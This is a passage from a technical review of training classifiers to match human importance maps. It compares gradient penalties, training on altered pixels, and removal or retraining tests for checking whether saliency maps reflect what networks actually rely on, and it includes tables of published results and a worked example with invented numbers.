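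They also trained a small network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position determined the class. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved between those points, so moving a point up or down could change its class. With strong weight decay, the curves disappeared.

### Training on large changes

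Heo, Piratla and colleagues propose to train directly on changes to the irrelevant pixels. For each training image $x_n$ with label $y_n$ and a mask $m_n$ that marks the irrelevant pixels, they minimize

$$\sum_n \left\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n),\, y_n\big) \right\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\epsilon$ is a change of at most $\kappa$ to each masked pixel. The second term is the highest loss that any such change can cause. In the lawn example, a $\kappa$ of 2 would allow the flip from 1 to −1, so the loss for $\tanh(5b)$ would be large even though the function is nearly flat at both ends.

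Finding the most damaging change exactly is usually too hard, so they try three approximations. One averages the loss over random noise, one searches for a damaging change with a few gradient steps, and one calculates an upper limit on the damage by passing a range of values for every pixel through the network. For training of this kind, they prove an upper bound in the two-input setting:

$$\left|f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2)\right| \;\le\; 2\,C\,s\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

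The important quantity is $C$, the largest distance along the shortcut from any possible input to an input on which training achieved a low loss. The other new terms are the largest distance along the shortcut from any input to the training data, and the largest value of the function. If training reaches every value of the shortcut, $C$ and the bound are both zero, however rough the function is. In the experiment with points in a plane, the method that passes ranges through the network produced a nearly vertical boundary without weight decay.

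This approach has its own weakness when there are many irrelevant pixels. Heo, Piratla and colleagues show this for linear regression with random noise. Each of $D$ irrelevant features equals the label exactly, and the one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. After training, the relevant feature has a weight of $K/(K+D)$ and the irrelevant ones share the rest. With $K = 100$ and one irrelevant feature, the relevant feature gets 99% of the weight. With 392 irrelevant features, half the pixels in an MNIST image, it gets only 20%. Independent noise in each pixel averages out over many pixels, so their mean still predicts the label well.

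Combining the two methods can help, because a gradient penalty acts on every pixel directly. Heo, Piratla and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of images. Their version of Decoy MNIST is much harder than the original because the decoy fills half of the picture and, in the test images, corresponds to a wrong digit. They tested the plant images with a constant background. Their ImageNet subset has six classes and about 600 images, with masks for regions that people had confirmed were irrelevant. The table gives accuracy in percent, which for the first three datasets is measured on the group of images where the network did worst, such as a particular digit. "Damaging changes" refers to the search with gradient steps.

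| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions | ImageNet subset | ImageNet subset with noise on irrelevant regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 96.4 | 87.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 88.3 | 82.2 |
| Damaging changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 94.6 | 93.8 |

On the ImageNet subset, noise on the irrelevant regions lowered accuracy by 8.9 points for the ordinary network, 6.1 for the network with the gradient penalty and 0.8 for the network with both methods. The gradient penalty reduced the dependence on those regions a little, but the network became 8 points less accurate on unaltered images. We would expect that loss of accuracy if the penalty worked partly by smoothing the whole function.

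The paper is inconsistent about the gradient penalty's worst digit on Decoy MNIST, giving 46.2% in one place and 28.1% in a separate comparison of settings. The combined method leads by a wide margin with either figure.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues also measured gradients on the Decoy MNIST training images. The gradient penalty shrank the gradients on both halves of the image. The median was 0.0023 on the decoy half, about a quarter of that on the digit half. With the method that passes ranges of pixel values through the network, the median was 6.7 on the decoy half, about a twentieth of that on the digit half. Yet the two networks had similar accuracy on the worst digit, at 46.2% and 47.6%. The absolute size of a gradient on a shortcut is therefore a poor guide to how much the shortcut reduces accuracy. The neural harmonizer avoids this problem by standardizing its maps, but standardization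 doesn't help with a function that is flat at the training images and steep between them.

### Weak and strong noise on plant backgrounds

The plant images provide a more direct test of whether a gradient penalty protects only against small changes. Heo, Piratla and colleagues added random noise of three strengths to the background and measured balanced accuracy:

| Training | Noise of strength 1 | Noise of strength 10 | Noise of strength 30 |
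|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 59.8% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 71.6% | 68.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient penalty and damaging changes | 69.8% | 69.5% | 67.5% |

With weak noise, the gradient penalty alone worked about as well as the combined method. With the strongest noise, the penalty alone was no better than ordinary training, while the combined method kept most of its accuracy. We would see this pattern if the penalty had made the network insensitive to the background near the training images but not further away. The comparison somewhat favours the combined method, which was trained on altered backgrounds and may just be better at classifying strange-looking images.

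Training on large changes doesn't guarantee success either. Heo, Piratla and colleagues replaced the colourful patches beside benign lesions in the skin images with the average colour of the picture. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained on damaging changes, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained on ranges of pixel values. Both networks evidently still used the patch to identify benign lesions, though accuracy after removal varied by about 17 points between runs.

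The harmonizer loss contains no term for large changes to the image, so a harmonized network could still respond strongly to removing a lawn, even if the lawn is dark in its gradient map. These results show that a good gradient map can't rule this out, but not that harmonized networks behave this way.

### Other explanation methods as a check

If a network now relies on different features, explanation methods not used in training should usually show the change. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz tested this in text classification, where human annotators mark words instead of parts of pictures. Much of this work rests on the finding that training on such annotations helps with unfamiliar text. For example, *Er-test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports that it made little difference on familiar kinds of text but could greatly improve performance on new ones. A common explanation is that the classifiers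 rely more on the words people consider relevant.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a transformer to decide whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They added a loss that penalized differences between the network's scores for the words and the human annotations, using one of three explanation methods:

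- Top-layer attention uses the attention weights of the last layer only.
- Attention rollout combines attention weights from all layers.
- Input times gradient multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to it.

They then applied these methods and three others to every trained network. ALTI and DecompX both follow information through all the layers and account for transformer components besides attention. Ferreira and colleagues used DecompX with and without the final classifier. The table shows how well each method's scores agreed with the human annotations. Agreement is the probability, in percent, that a word people marked scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50 is chance.

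| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier | DecompX without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Added loss on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Added loss on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Added loss on input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

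Ferreira and colleagues found that training on attention raised agreement from 35.6 to 78.6 when they measured it with attention. When they measured it with other methods, agreement hardly changed, apart from a modest rise for ALTI. For the methods not used in the loss, word rankings before and after training differed about as much as those of two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points.

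This is probably because each position in the last layer no longer represents a single word. The lower layers have already mixed in information from the rest of the sentence, so a network can attend strongly to the position of "wonderful" while that position carries information from words nobody marked. Measurements at every layer fit this explanation, since attention came to match the annotations only at the top of the network.

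Still, these networks did slightly better on new kinds of text. On a second set of film reviews, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives both classes equal weight, rose from 91.0 to 93.1. Much of the average gain came from having fewer bad runs. Since the other methods showed almost no change in which words mattered, the improvement fits the regularization view better than the idea that the classifiers had come to rely on the words people consider important.

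### When the other methods do change

The losses on rollout and on input times gradient barely changed even the maps they were supposed to improve, so Ferreira and colleagues tried a stricter form of training. They first minimized the map loss alone to find how low it could go, then minimized the classification loss while requiring the map loss to stay close to that minimum.

| Strict training on | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier | DecompX without |
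|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Attention rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Strict training on attention still mainly affected attention. Strict training on rollout raised agreement under every method, but it lowered the F1 score from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original test set and also lowered it on all four sets of new text. Strict training on input times gradient lowered the F1 score to 91.6 on the original test set and from 91.0 to 75.8 on the second set of film reviews, with large differences between runs.

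When Ferreira and colleagues increased the weight of the map loss, the classification loss rose. This is a problem for the argument that a network can satisfy both losses by using the features that people marked. The annotations may have left out words in the film reviews that would help a classifier, just as ClickMe players seldom selected a dog's legs, which could help an image network.

Input times gradient is the closest of the three to the harmonizer's maps. It depends on the whole network, so a network can't make it misleading by moving information around in the lower layers. But its results don't clearly predict the effect of harmonization. With the ordinary combined loss, the trained map hardly improved, whereas the harmonizer greatly improved its maps. With strict training, the trained map improved by about 31 points, but the score under DecompX with the classifier rose by only 3.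 That small rise deserves some weight because DecompX was among the methods that best predicted how keeping or removing words would affect an ordinary network.

All this evidence comes from one text task and one pretrained network. Ferreira and colleagues also judged whether the trained networks relied on different words by comparing explanation methods, without removing the words from the networks' inputs. If the explanation methods not used in training missed a real change, the researchers would have mistaken it for a change in the map alone.

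A small vision experiment supports the same conclusion. Heo, Piratla and colleagues trained a three-layer vision transformer on their version of Decoy MNIST with a loss on its attention maps. Average accuracy was 19.0%, compared with 10.0% with labels only, and accuracy on the worst digit stayed at 8.1%. Training the same kind of network on damaging changes gave 64.6% and 37.4%. They report only accuracy, so the attention maps may not have improved.

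### Grey squares under three explanation methods

Friedrich and colleagues compared methods on image networks with a known shortcut, so they could check the maps against behaviour. Their wrong-reason score measures how much of each decoy square a map highlights, as the percentage of the square's pixels that score above a threshold. They used three explanation methods: the input gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME repeatedly alters parts of an image and fits a simple model to the network's outputs.

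The table gives results for digits. One network trained with no map loss, on extra copies of the images with the squares randomized. It is a useful comparison because this training directly taught it that the squares were uninformative. HINT's loss rewards a Grad-CAM map for matching the digit instead of penalizing it for marking the square.

| Training | Accuracy with random squares | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
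|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.9% | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| HINT | 96.6% | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| Randomized squares, no map loss | 98.9% | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

Here, the penalty on input gradients also lowered the scores under Grad-CAM and LIME, which were not part of the loss, to about the level of the network trained on randomized squares. The two networks were equally accurate, which confirms that the penalized network had largely stopped using the squares.

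However, the trained map's gradient score fell too far, to 0.0, while the network trained on randomized squares scored 7.3 with practically the same accuracy. Each penalty pushed the score of its own map below that of this comparison network, which Friedrich and colleagues describe as overfitting to the explanation method in the loss. The LIME score was too high, at 37 for a network whose accuracy shows almost no trace of the shortcut. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison network whose behaviour is known.

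Friedrich and colleagues tested whether any penalty would have had this effect by moving the masks to parts of the picture that contained neither the square nor the digit. Ross's gradient penalty then raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, compared with 19.9 with the correct masks, so its success depended mainly on the masks being correct. Rieger and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 17.8 points with the misplaced masks and 18.2 with the correct ones, which looks like a regularizing effect.

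HINT is closer to the harmonizer than the penalties are, because it rewards a match with the useful region. Its Grad-CAM maps were a misleading guide to its accuracy in both tests. On digits, accuracy rose by almost 18 points, although the maps marked more of the squares than before. On pictures of clothing with the same squares, the Grad-CAM score improved, falling from 34.8 to 27.8, but accuracy stayed at 58%, against 89% for a network trained on pictures without squares.

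The results for skin lesions are harder to interpret. A penalty on Grad-CAM lowered the wrong-reason score for the colourful patches from 35.2 to 0.9 when measured with Grad-CAM, from 33.2 to 11.9 with the input gradient and from 63.6 to 34.7 with LIME. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the method is useful, but that assumes the maps show what the network uses. Accuracy stayed at 88.4%, but the test images contained no patches, so it couldn't be used to check that assumption.

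### Agreement and disagreement between methods

When only the trained method's maps improve, as with attention in the text classifiers, this suggests that training changed mainly the map. The evidence is stronger if the other methods would have shown a real change in how the model decides. Ferreira and colleagues could partly check this, because strict training on rollout changed the maps from all their methods.

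Fel and colleagues report only one such check for the harmonizer, using attention rollout, which agreed with ClickMe no better in the harmonized vision transformer than in the ordinary one. Rollout can miss real changes, but in the text classifiers, strict training on input times gradient raised rollout's agreement from 27.9 to 42.9. The harmonizer's result therefore counts somewhat more against the view that the network's strategy changed, although text classifiers are a weak guide to networks that recognize objects. Comparing several methods across the harmonized convolutional networks would be more informative.

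Agreement among explanation methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because one manipulation can affect many of them at once. When Dimanov and colleagues hid a sensitive feature from gradients, its measured importance also fell under five other methods. Some of the manipulations in Heo, Joo and Moon's 2019 fooling experiments also affected methods they did not target.

The lawn example shows how this can happen. For $\tanh(5b)$ at $b = 1$, the gradient is about 0.0009, and so is input times gradient. SmoothGrad gives about 0.0015 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. All three methods wrongly indicate that the lawn hardly matters, because none of them measures the function far from the training image. Integrated gradients, which adds up the slope along a path from a reference image, gives almost exactly 1 if the path starts at $b = 0$. That doesn't make it a better training target,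 though. When Heo, Piratla and colleagues penalized integrated gradients on their Decoy MNIST, average accuracy was only 26.7%, compared with 72.5% for the plain gradient penalty.

A shift shared by every logit can make an even wider range of methods agree, because gradients, integrated gradients and LIME all include it when they explain the "dog" logit. Applying the methods to probabilities removes this problem, and using methods that make large changes to the image reduces the problem of flat slopes. A method that does both is close to covering the face and checking whether the network still classifies the image as "dog".

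## Removal and replacement tests, and what each can show

Covering the dog's face directly tests whether the network relies on it, but the result also depends on what covers the face, the size and shape of the cover, and which output the experimenter records. Some common versions of the test can't distinguish a network that decides differently from one where only the saliency map has changed.

### Deletion and insertion curves

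In a deletion test, the experimenter ranks an image's pixels by a saliency map, then replaces them a few at a time with a filler such as black, starting with the highest-ranked. After each step, the experimenter records the network's probability for the class it originally chose, continuing until none of the image is left. The insertion test does the reverse, starting from an empty image and adding the highest-ranked pixels first. Fel credits both tests to Petsiuk and colleagues (2018). The score is the area under the curve of recorded probabilities. A small area is good for deletion, because the probability fell early, and a large area is good for insertion.

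These scores measure how well a map's ranking predicts which pixels matter to one network. If we compare an ordinary and a harmonized network, each with its own map, both the map and the network differ, and we can't tell which caused a difference in the scores. To compare the networks, we need to remove the same pixels in the same order from both, for example in the order of the human importance maps. Heo, Joo and Moon checked their fooled network this way.

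The filler also matters a great deal. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, removing patches in four ways. Two replaced patches with a very dark or very bright value that never occurs in the scans, and a third used the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, needs no filler because it excludes patches from the transformer's attention. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and for the two best methods. Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that also uses gradients.

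| Order of removal | Dark value | Bright value | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With the dark value, Grad-CAM beat the random order by only 0.008, compared with 0.176 with attention masking. Someone who tested only with dark patches would conclude that the maps contain almost no information about the network. Such strange patches probably ruin the prediction wherever they appear. With the lowest intensity in each scan, the gap was 0.153, nearly as large as with attention masking, so staying within the range of real values may matter most, although Poolpol and colleagues blame fixed intensities in general. They also report that the order of the two best methods depends on the filler, but those differences are well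 within the margins of error. The network was only 57% accurate, so the pattern may differ for more accurate ones.

Some deletion and insertion results are wrong. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect map that can outscore leading saliency methods on existing measures.

### Hiding a region and showing only that region

An experimenter can hide a region to see whether the network needs it, or hide everything else to see whether the region is enough. Let $s$ be the probability of the class that the network chose for the full image $x$. For a region $R$, the two scores are

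$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x \text{ with only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

A low sufficiency score means the region alone is enough for the network to make its prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score means the network needs the region. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

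A toy network shows how this can happen. Let its probability for "dog" be

$$s = 0.1 + 0.5\max(\text{face}, \text{body}) + 0.3\,\text{lawn}$$

where each feature is 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. With everything visible, the probability is 0.9.

| Region | Probability with only this region visible | Probability with only this region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Body | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Lawn | 0.4 | 0.6 |
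| Face and body | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When we show the network one region at a time, the dog's face matters more than the lawn. When we hide one region at a time, the lawn matters but the face doesn't. Both results are correct, because the network can use the face but doesn't need it while the body is visible. Its dependence on the dog appears only when we hide the face and body together.

Human importance maps mark small regions, so a network trained on them could learn to use faces, still recognize dogs by their legs, and lose little accuracy when someone covers the face. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, point out that this kind of redundancy slows the fall in accuracy when an experimenter removes the most relevant inputs first. They therefore focus on removing the least relevant inputs first and seeing how long the network stays accurate. *What Pixels Are Enough?*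 (2026) describes such a test for images, in which the experimenters remove up to 90% of the pixels.

However, an image that shows only a small region is mostly blank, so it is less like an ordinary photograph than a picture of a dog with its face covered. Networks trained on incomplete images also have an advantage in this test, as in Ying and colleagues' experiments.

### What a network's response to an unnatural image means

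A common objection to removal tests is that accuracy may fall because the altered image looks strange rather than because it lacks information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is incomplete. For a given trained network, the replacement certainly caused the change in the prediction. But the network has never learned how to respond to such an input, so its response may depend largely on accidents of training, such as its random starting weights. People expect the test to show what the network learned from data.

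Their example is a network trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, an experimenter replaces it with a mask symbol and checks how the output changes. But the symbol never occurred in training, so the network's output for it, and therefore the measured importance, is largely arbitrary.

Hase and colleagues propose training on incomplete inputs as well, by adding a copy of each training text with a random 50% to 95% of its content removed. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made networks up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, they used random search to find the words whose removal did the most damage. The comprehensiveness score was 55.8 for ordinary networks and 31.6 for networks trained on incomplete texts as well.

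They take the difference as a sign that unnatural inputs distort the scores. Part of the difference could also be a real change in strategy, since training on incomplete texts encourages a network to use several words instead of one. Giving a finished harmonized network extra training on incomplete images might likewise change the strategy being studied, so it would be safer to train the ordinary and harmonized networks on the same incomplete images from the start.

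### Noise on the object or the background

Noise damages a region without removing it completely. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, created RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. It includes outlines of each object and of attributes such as wings, wheels and floppy ears. They added random noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths, and measured accuracy. Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ their mean. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is

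$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

RFS is the accuracy with noise on the background minus the accuracy with noise on the object, divided by the largest gap possible given their mean. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if noise on the object does more harm. The scaling can change which network seems to depend more on the object. For example, a network with 60% accuracy under object noise and 80% under background noise has a gap of 20 points and an RFS of 0.33, while one with accuracies of 85% and 95% has a gap of 10 points and an RFS of 0.5.

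After Moayeri and colleagues fitted a new final layer to each network, every network reached at least 90% accuracy on clean images, but their RFS differed widely. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, much lower than ordinary ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced backgrounds with grey, so the result doesn't depend on using noise.

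An adversarially trained ResNet50 also had the best agreement with ClickMe in Linsley and colleagues' large library of networks, so the kind of network with the most human-looking gradients may depend more on backgrounds than ordinary ResNets do. The two studies used different networks and images, so the comparison is only suggestive. Within the RIVAL10 study itself, Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree across networks, despite the large differences in RFS, so this overlap was a poor guide to how much the networks relied on the object.

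Noise tests have their own limitations. Noise disrupts fine texture more than overall shape, so a network that recognizes a dog by its outline may appear not to rely on the dog. The results can also depend on the strength of the noise. Transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets with weak noise, but their RFS rose as the noise got stronger, while that of ResNets stayed about the same. Equal noise on every pixel also adds up to a larger total change in a larger region, but Moayeri and colleagues got similar results when they held the total change equal.

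### Swapped backgrounds

A background swap keeps the object and changes its surroundings. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and fish, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one test set, the new background came from a photograph of the same class. In another, it came from a random class, so it carried no information about the label.

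A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of those with a new background from the same class and 76.3% of those with a random background. The 6.0-point difference between the last two figures measures how much the network used the background's class. The network also lost 13.9 points when the new background suited the object, presumably because of rough edges and other effects of cutting and pasting. Comparing only the originals with the random backgrounds would include that loss and put the effect of the background's class at 19.9 points. For a ResNet-50 trained only on images from the nine classes, the difference between same-class and random backgrounds was 14.3 points.

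Xiao and colleagues also confirmed that the test can detect a real change in strategy. They trained a network on images with random backgrounds, which did not predict the label. Its accuracy was then nearly the same whether the backgrounds were same-class or random.

However, the gap combines two effects, because replacing a lawn with water removes evidence for "dog" and may also add evidence for "fish". The test also treats the object as a unit, so it can show that a network relies less on lawns, but not whether it has come to rely more on faces than on legs. The ClickMe maps do distinguish between parts of an object.

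### In-painting

In-painting fills a hole with plausible content, often using another network trained on photographs. This avoids black squares and pasted edges, but the filler can restore the evidence the experimenter removed. If a dog's ears and body remain visible, an in-painting network may paint a new face between them. The classifier then still outputs "dog", and the test wrongly suggests that the classifier doesn't need the face.

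Xiao and colleagues filled some of the holes in their images with repeated strips of the background. They avoided learned in-painting because it could carry over associations from its training data. They give the example of a network that fills a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect, because insects often sit on flowers.

Plausible replacements do not always disturb a network less than implausible ones. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text. One of them, averaging the network's predictions over replacement words suggested by a language model, regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best alternative. Image in-painting may work better, but researchers would have to check this for each classifier.

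### Removal followed by retraining

Removing pixels creates unnatural images, and Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training new networks on such images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. So the altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network couldn't use it.

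ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the pixels that a saliency method ranks highest from every training and test image. It then trains five networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the saliency method is supposed to be. By this measure, plain gradient maps were worse than choosing pixels at random.

But the new networks may use different features from the original. Suppose the original network recognized dogs only by the lawn. If the experimenter removes the lawn from every image, a new network can learn to use the face instead, and accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they evaluate differ from the one that produced the maps, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of which features are important in the dataset.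 Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework, which covers only tests on a fixed network.

This makes ROAR unsuitable for deciding between the views about map-alignment training. If human maps determine which pixels to remove, the test uses neither the ordinary nor the harmonized network, so the result is the same for both. If each network's own map determines this, the network affects the result only through its map, and whether that map is faithful is the point in dispute. ROAR with human maps could still measure how much information about the label the marked regions contain that the rest of the image lacks.

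Retraining also creates a new problem, because the network can learn to identify the class from the shape of the removed region, such as the silhouette of a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this class information leakage. It proposes ROAD, a variant of ROAR that fills the removed regions by noisy linear interpolation, which blends in the surrounding colours and adds a little noise. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), this keeps the retrained network from using the shape of the mask.

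The size of the removed area can also reveal the class. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with black backgrounds, so it could not learn about backgrounds. It still classified about 23% of background-only images correctly, compared with 11% expected from guessing, probably by using the size of the area where they had removed the object.

Holes of equal area can also do very different amounts of damage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper they updated for a workshop in 2026, removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of birds. They then retrained a network on each version:

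| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither kind of hole depended on a saliency map, so a map that marks one compact region can do well on ROAR just because of its shape. When Song and colleagues blurred existing maps, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, even though blurring a map can't add information about the network. The harmonizer rewards gradients that match human maps at coarse scales, so it may produce smoother maps, which could score better for the same reason.

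### Choosing the regions and the score in advance

To compare an ordinary network with a harmonized one, an experimenter should choose the regions from human data before looking at either network's saliency map. Otherwise, the two networks may be tested on different regions. Suppose hiding the lawn lowers each network's score by 25 points and hiding the face lowers it by 20. If the ordinary network's map marks the lawn and the harmonized network's map marks the face, hiding the marked region lowers the first score by 25 points and the second by 20. The networks seem to differ, although they rely on the same things to the same degree.

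Choosing regions afterwards also lets chance influence the selection. An experimenter who tries many regions and reports the most damaging one will tend to find larger drops in a network whose responses vary more. *What Pixels Are Enough?* describes a test on correctly classified images only, which is sensible for studying one network. A comparison of two networks should use the same images for both, such as those that both classify correctly. Otherwise, the more accurate network is tested on more of the difficult images.

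The experimenter should record accuracy or the probability of a fixed class rather than logits, because a shift shared by every logit can distort the result. Srinivas and Fleuret give another reason to avoid logits. If a logit measures how typical an image is of its class, the "dog" logit may fall simply because a dog with a covered face is a less typical dog picture.

Probabilities have a weakness too, because they hardly change when a network is very confident. In a two-class network, hiding the face might reduce the lead of the "dog" logit from 10 to 5. The probability would fall only from 0.99995 to 0.993, and accuracy wouldn't change. The correct logit's lead over its strongest rival is a useful addition to accuracy, because it would show this loss and doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount.

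### A worked comparison with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 photographs with human importance maps. In each one, the experimenter hides the diagnostic region, meaning the part that people marked most. In a second copy, the experimenter hides a region of the same size and shape elsewhere. Let $D$ be the number of accuracy points that a network loses in the first case and $E$ the number it loses in the second. The comparison between a trained network and an ordinary one is

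$$\Delta = (D_{\text{trained}} - E_{\text{trained}}) - (D_{\text{ordinary}} - E_{\text{ordinary}})$$

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Network | $D$ | $E$ | $D - E$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 25 | −5 | |
| Changed strategy | 40 | 8 | 32 | 37 |
| Changed map only | 20 | 25 | −5 | 0 |
| Generally more robust | 12 | 17 | −5 | 0 |

The ordinary network loses 20 points when the diagnostic regions are hidden and 25 when the others are, so it depends slightly more on the others. If training changes the strategy, hiding the diagnostic regions does much more damage than before and hiding the others does much less, so $\Delta$ is 37. If training changes only the map, both losses stay the same and $\Delta$ is zero. $\Delta$ is also zero for a network that only gets better at handling incomplete images, because it loses 8 points less in both cases. Its raw losses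 of 12 and 17 distinguish it from the network with only a new map.

Subtracting $E$ from $D$ cancels any effect that lowers accuracy by the same number of points in both regions, such as damage from the filler if it is equal in both. It also cancels the network's accuracy on complete images, which is part of both losses. This helps when a harmonized network is more accurate to begin with.

But robustness may reduce both losses by the same percentage instead of the same number of points. A 40% reduction would turn losses of 20 and 25 points into 12 and 15, giving a $\Delta$ of 2. If the ordinary network lost 40 and 20 points, halving both would give a $\Delta$ of −10, although the diagnostic regions would still matter twice as much as the others. Experimenters should therefore report the raw losses and their ratio alongside $\Delta$.

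If accuracy on the altered images is about 60% and the four measurements are independent, $\Delta$ has a margin of error of about 6 points with 1,000 photographs. A result of 2 points could therefore easily be due to chance, unlike a result of 37. Using the same photographs for all four measurements would usually reduce the error.

What the comparison measures depends on where the other region lies. If it lies on the lawn, a positive $\Delta$ shows that the network has come to depend more on the dog relative to its background. If it lies on the dog's legs, the comparison is between the face and the rest of the dog. One way to match the two regions in shape and typical position is to take the other region from a different photograph's human map and discard cases where the two overlap.

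Even a $\Delta$ of 37 wouldn't show that the network uses a face as people do, or that the human content of the maps caused the change. To establish the cause, the experimenter would have to run the same test on networks trained on control maps. A $\Delta$ of zero wouldn't rule out a real change, because the network could have learned to use both the face and the body, so the experimenter should also show each network only the diagnostic region.

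The table below shows what each view predicts for a harmonized network compared with an ordinary one. The regularization column assumes that the penalty makes the network more robust in general. If the penalty changes the network's strategy instead, only networks trained on control maps can show whether the change came from the human maps or from the penalty itself.

| Test | The strategy changed | Only the map changed | The benefit comes from regularization |
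|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve in the order of each network's own map | May improve or worsen | Probably worsens | May improve or worsen |
| Deletion curve in the order of human maps | Falls faster, compared with a random order | Stays the same | Falls more slowly in any order |
| Showing only the diagnostic region | Accuracy rises more than with other regions of equal size | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy rises with any region |
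| Hiding the diagnostic region or an equal area elsewhere | The diagnostic region matters more and the other less | Both losses stay the same | Both losses shrink |
| Noise on the object or background | Relative foreground sensitivity rises | Both accuracies stay the same | Both accuracies rise |
| Same-class or random backgrounds | The accuracy gap shrinks | The gap stays the same | Accuracy rises on both, with little change in the gap |
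| In-painting the diagnostic region | The loss grows, unless the filler restores the feature | The loss stays the same | The loss shrinks, as it does for other regions |
| Removing human-marked regions and retraining (ROAR) | No difference, because neither network takes part | No difference | No difference |

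## What tests on networks trained with human maps have found

The most direct published test of harmonized networks measures their answers to pictures that show only the parts people selected. The Brown group has also searched for the smallest image changes that make harmonized networks err, and several groups have trained other networks on clicks, drawn annotations or eye movements. But no known published test hides the same regions from a harmonized network and an ordinary one, so the evidence on whether harmonized networks need the features people use is indirect.

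### The reveal experiment

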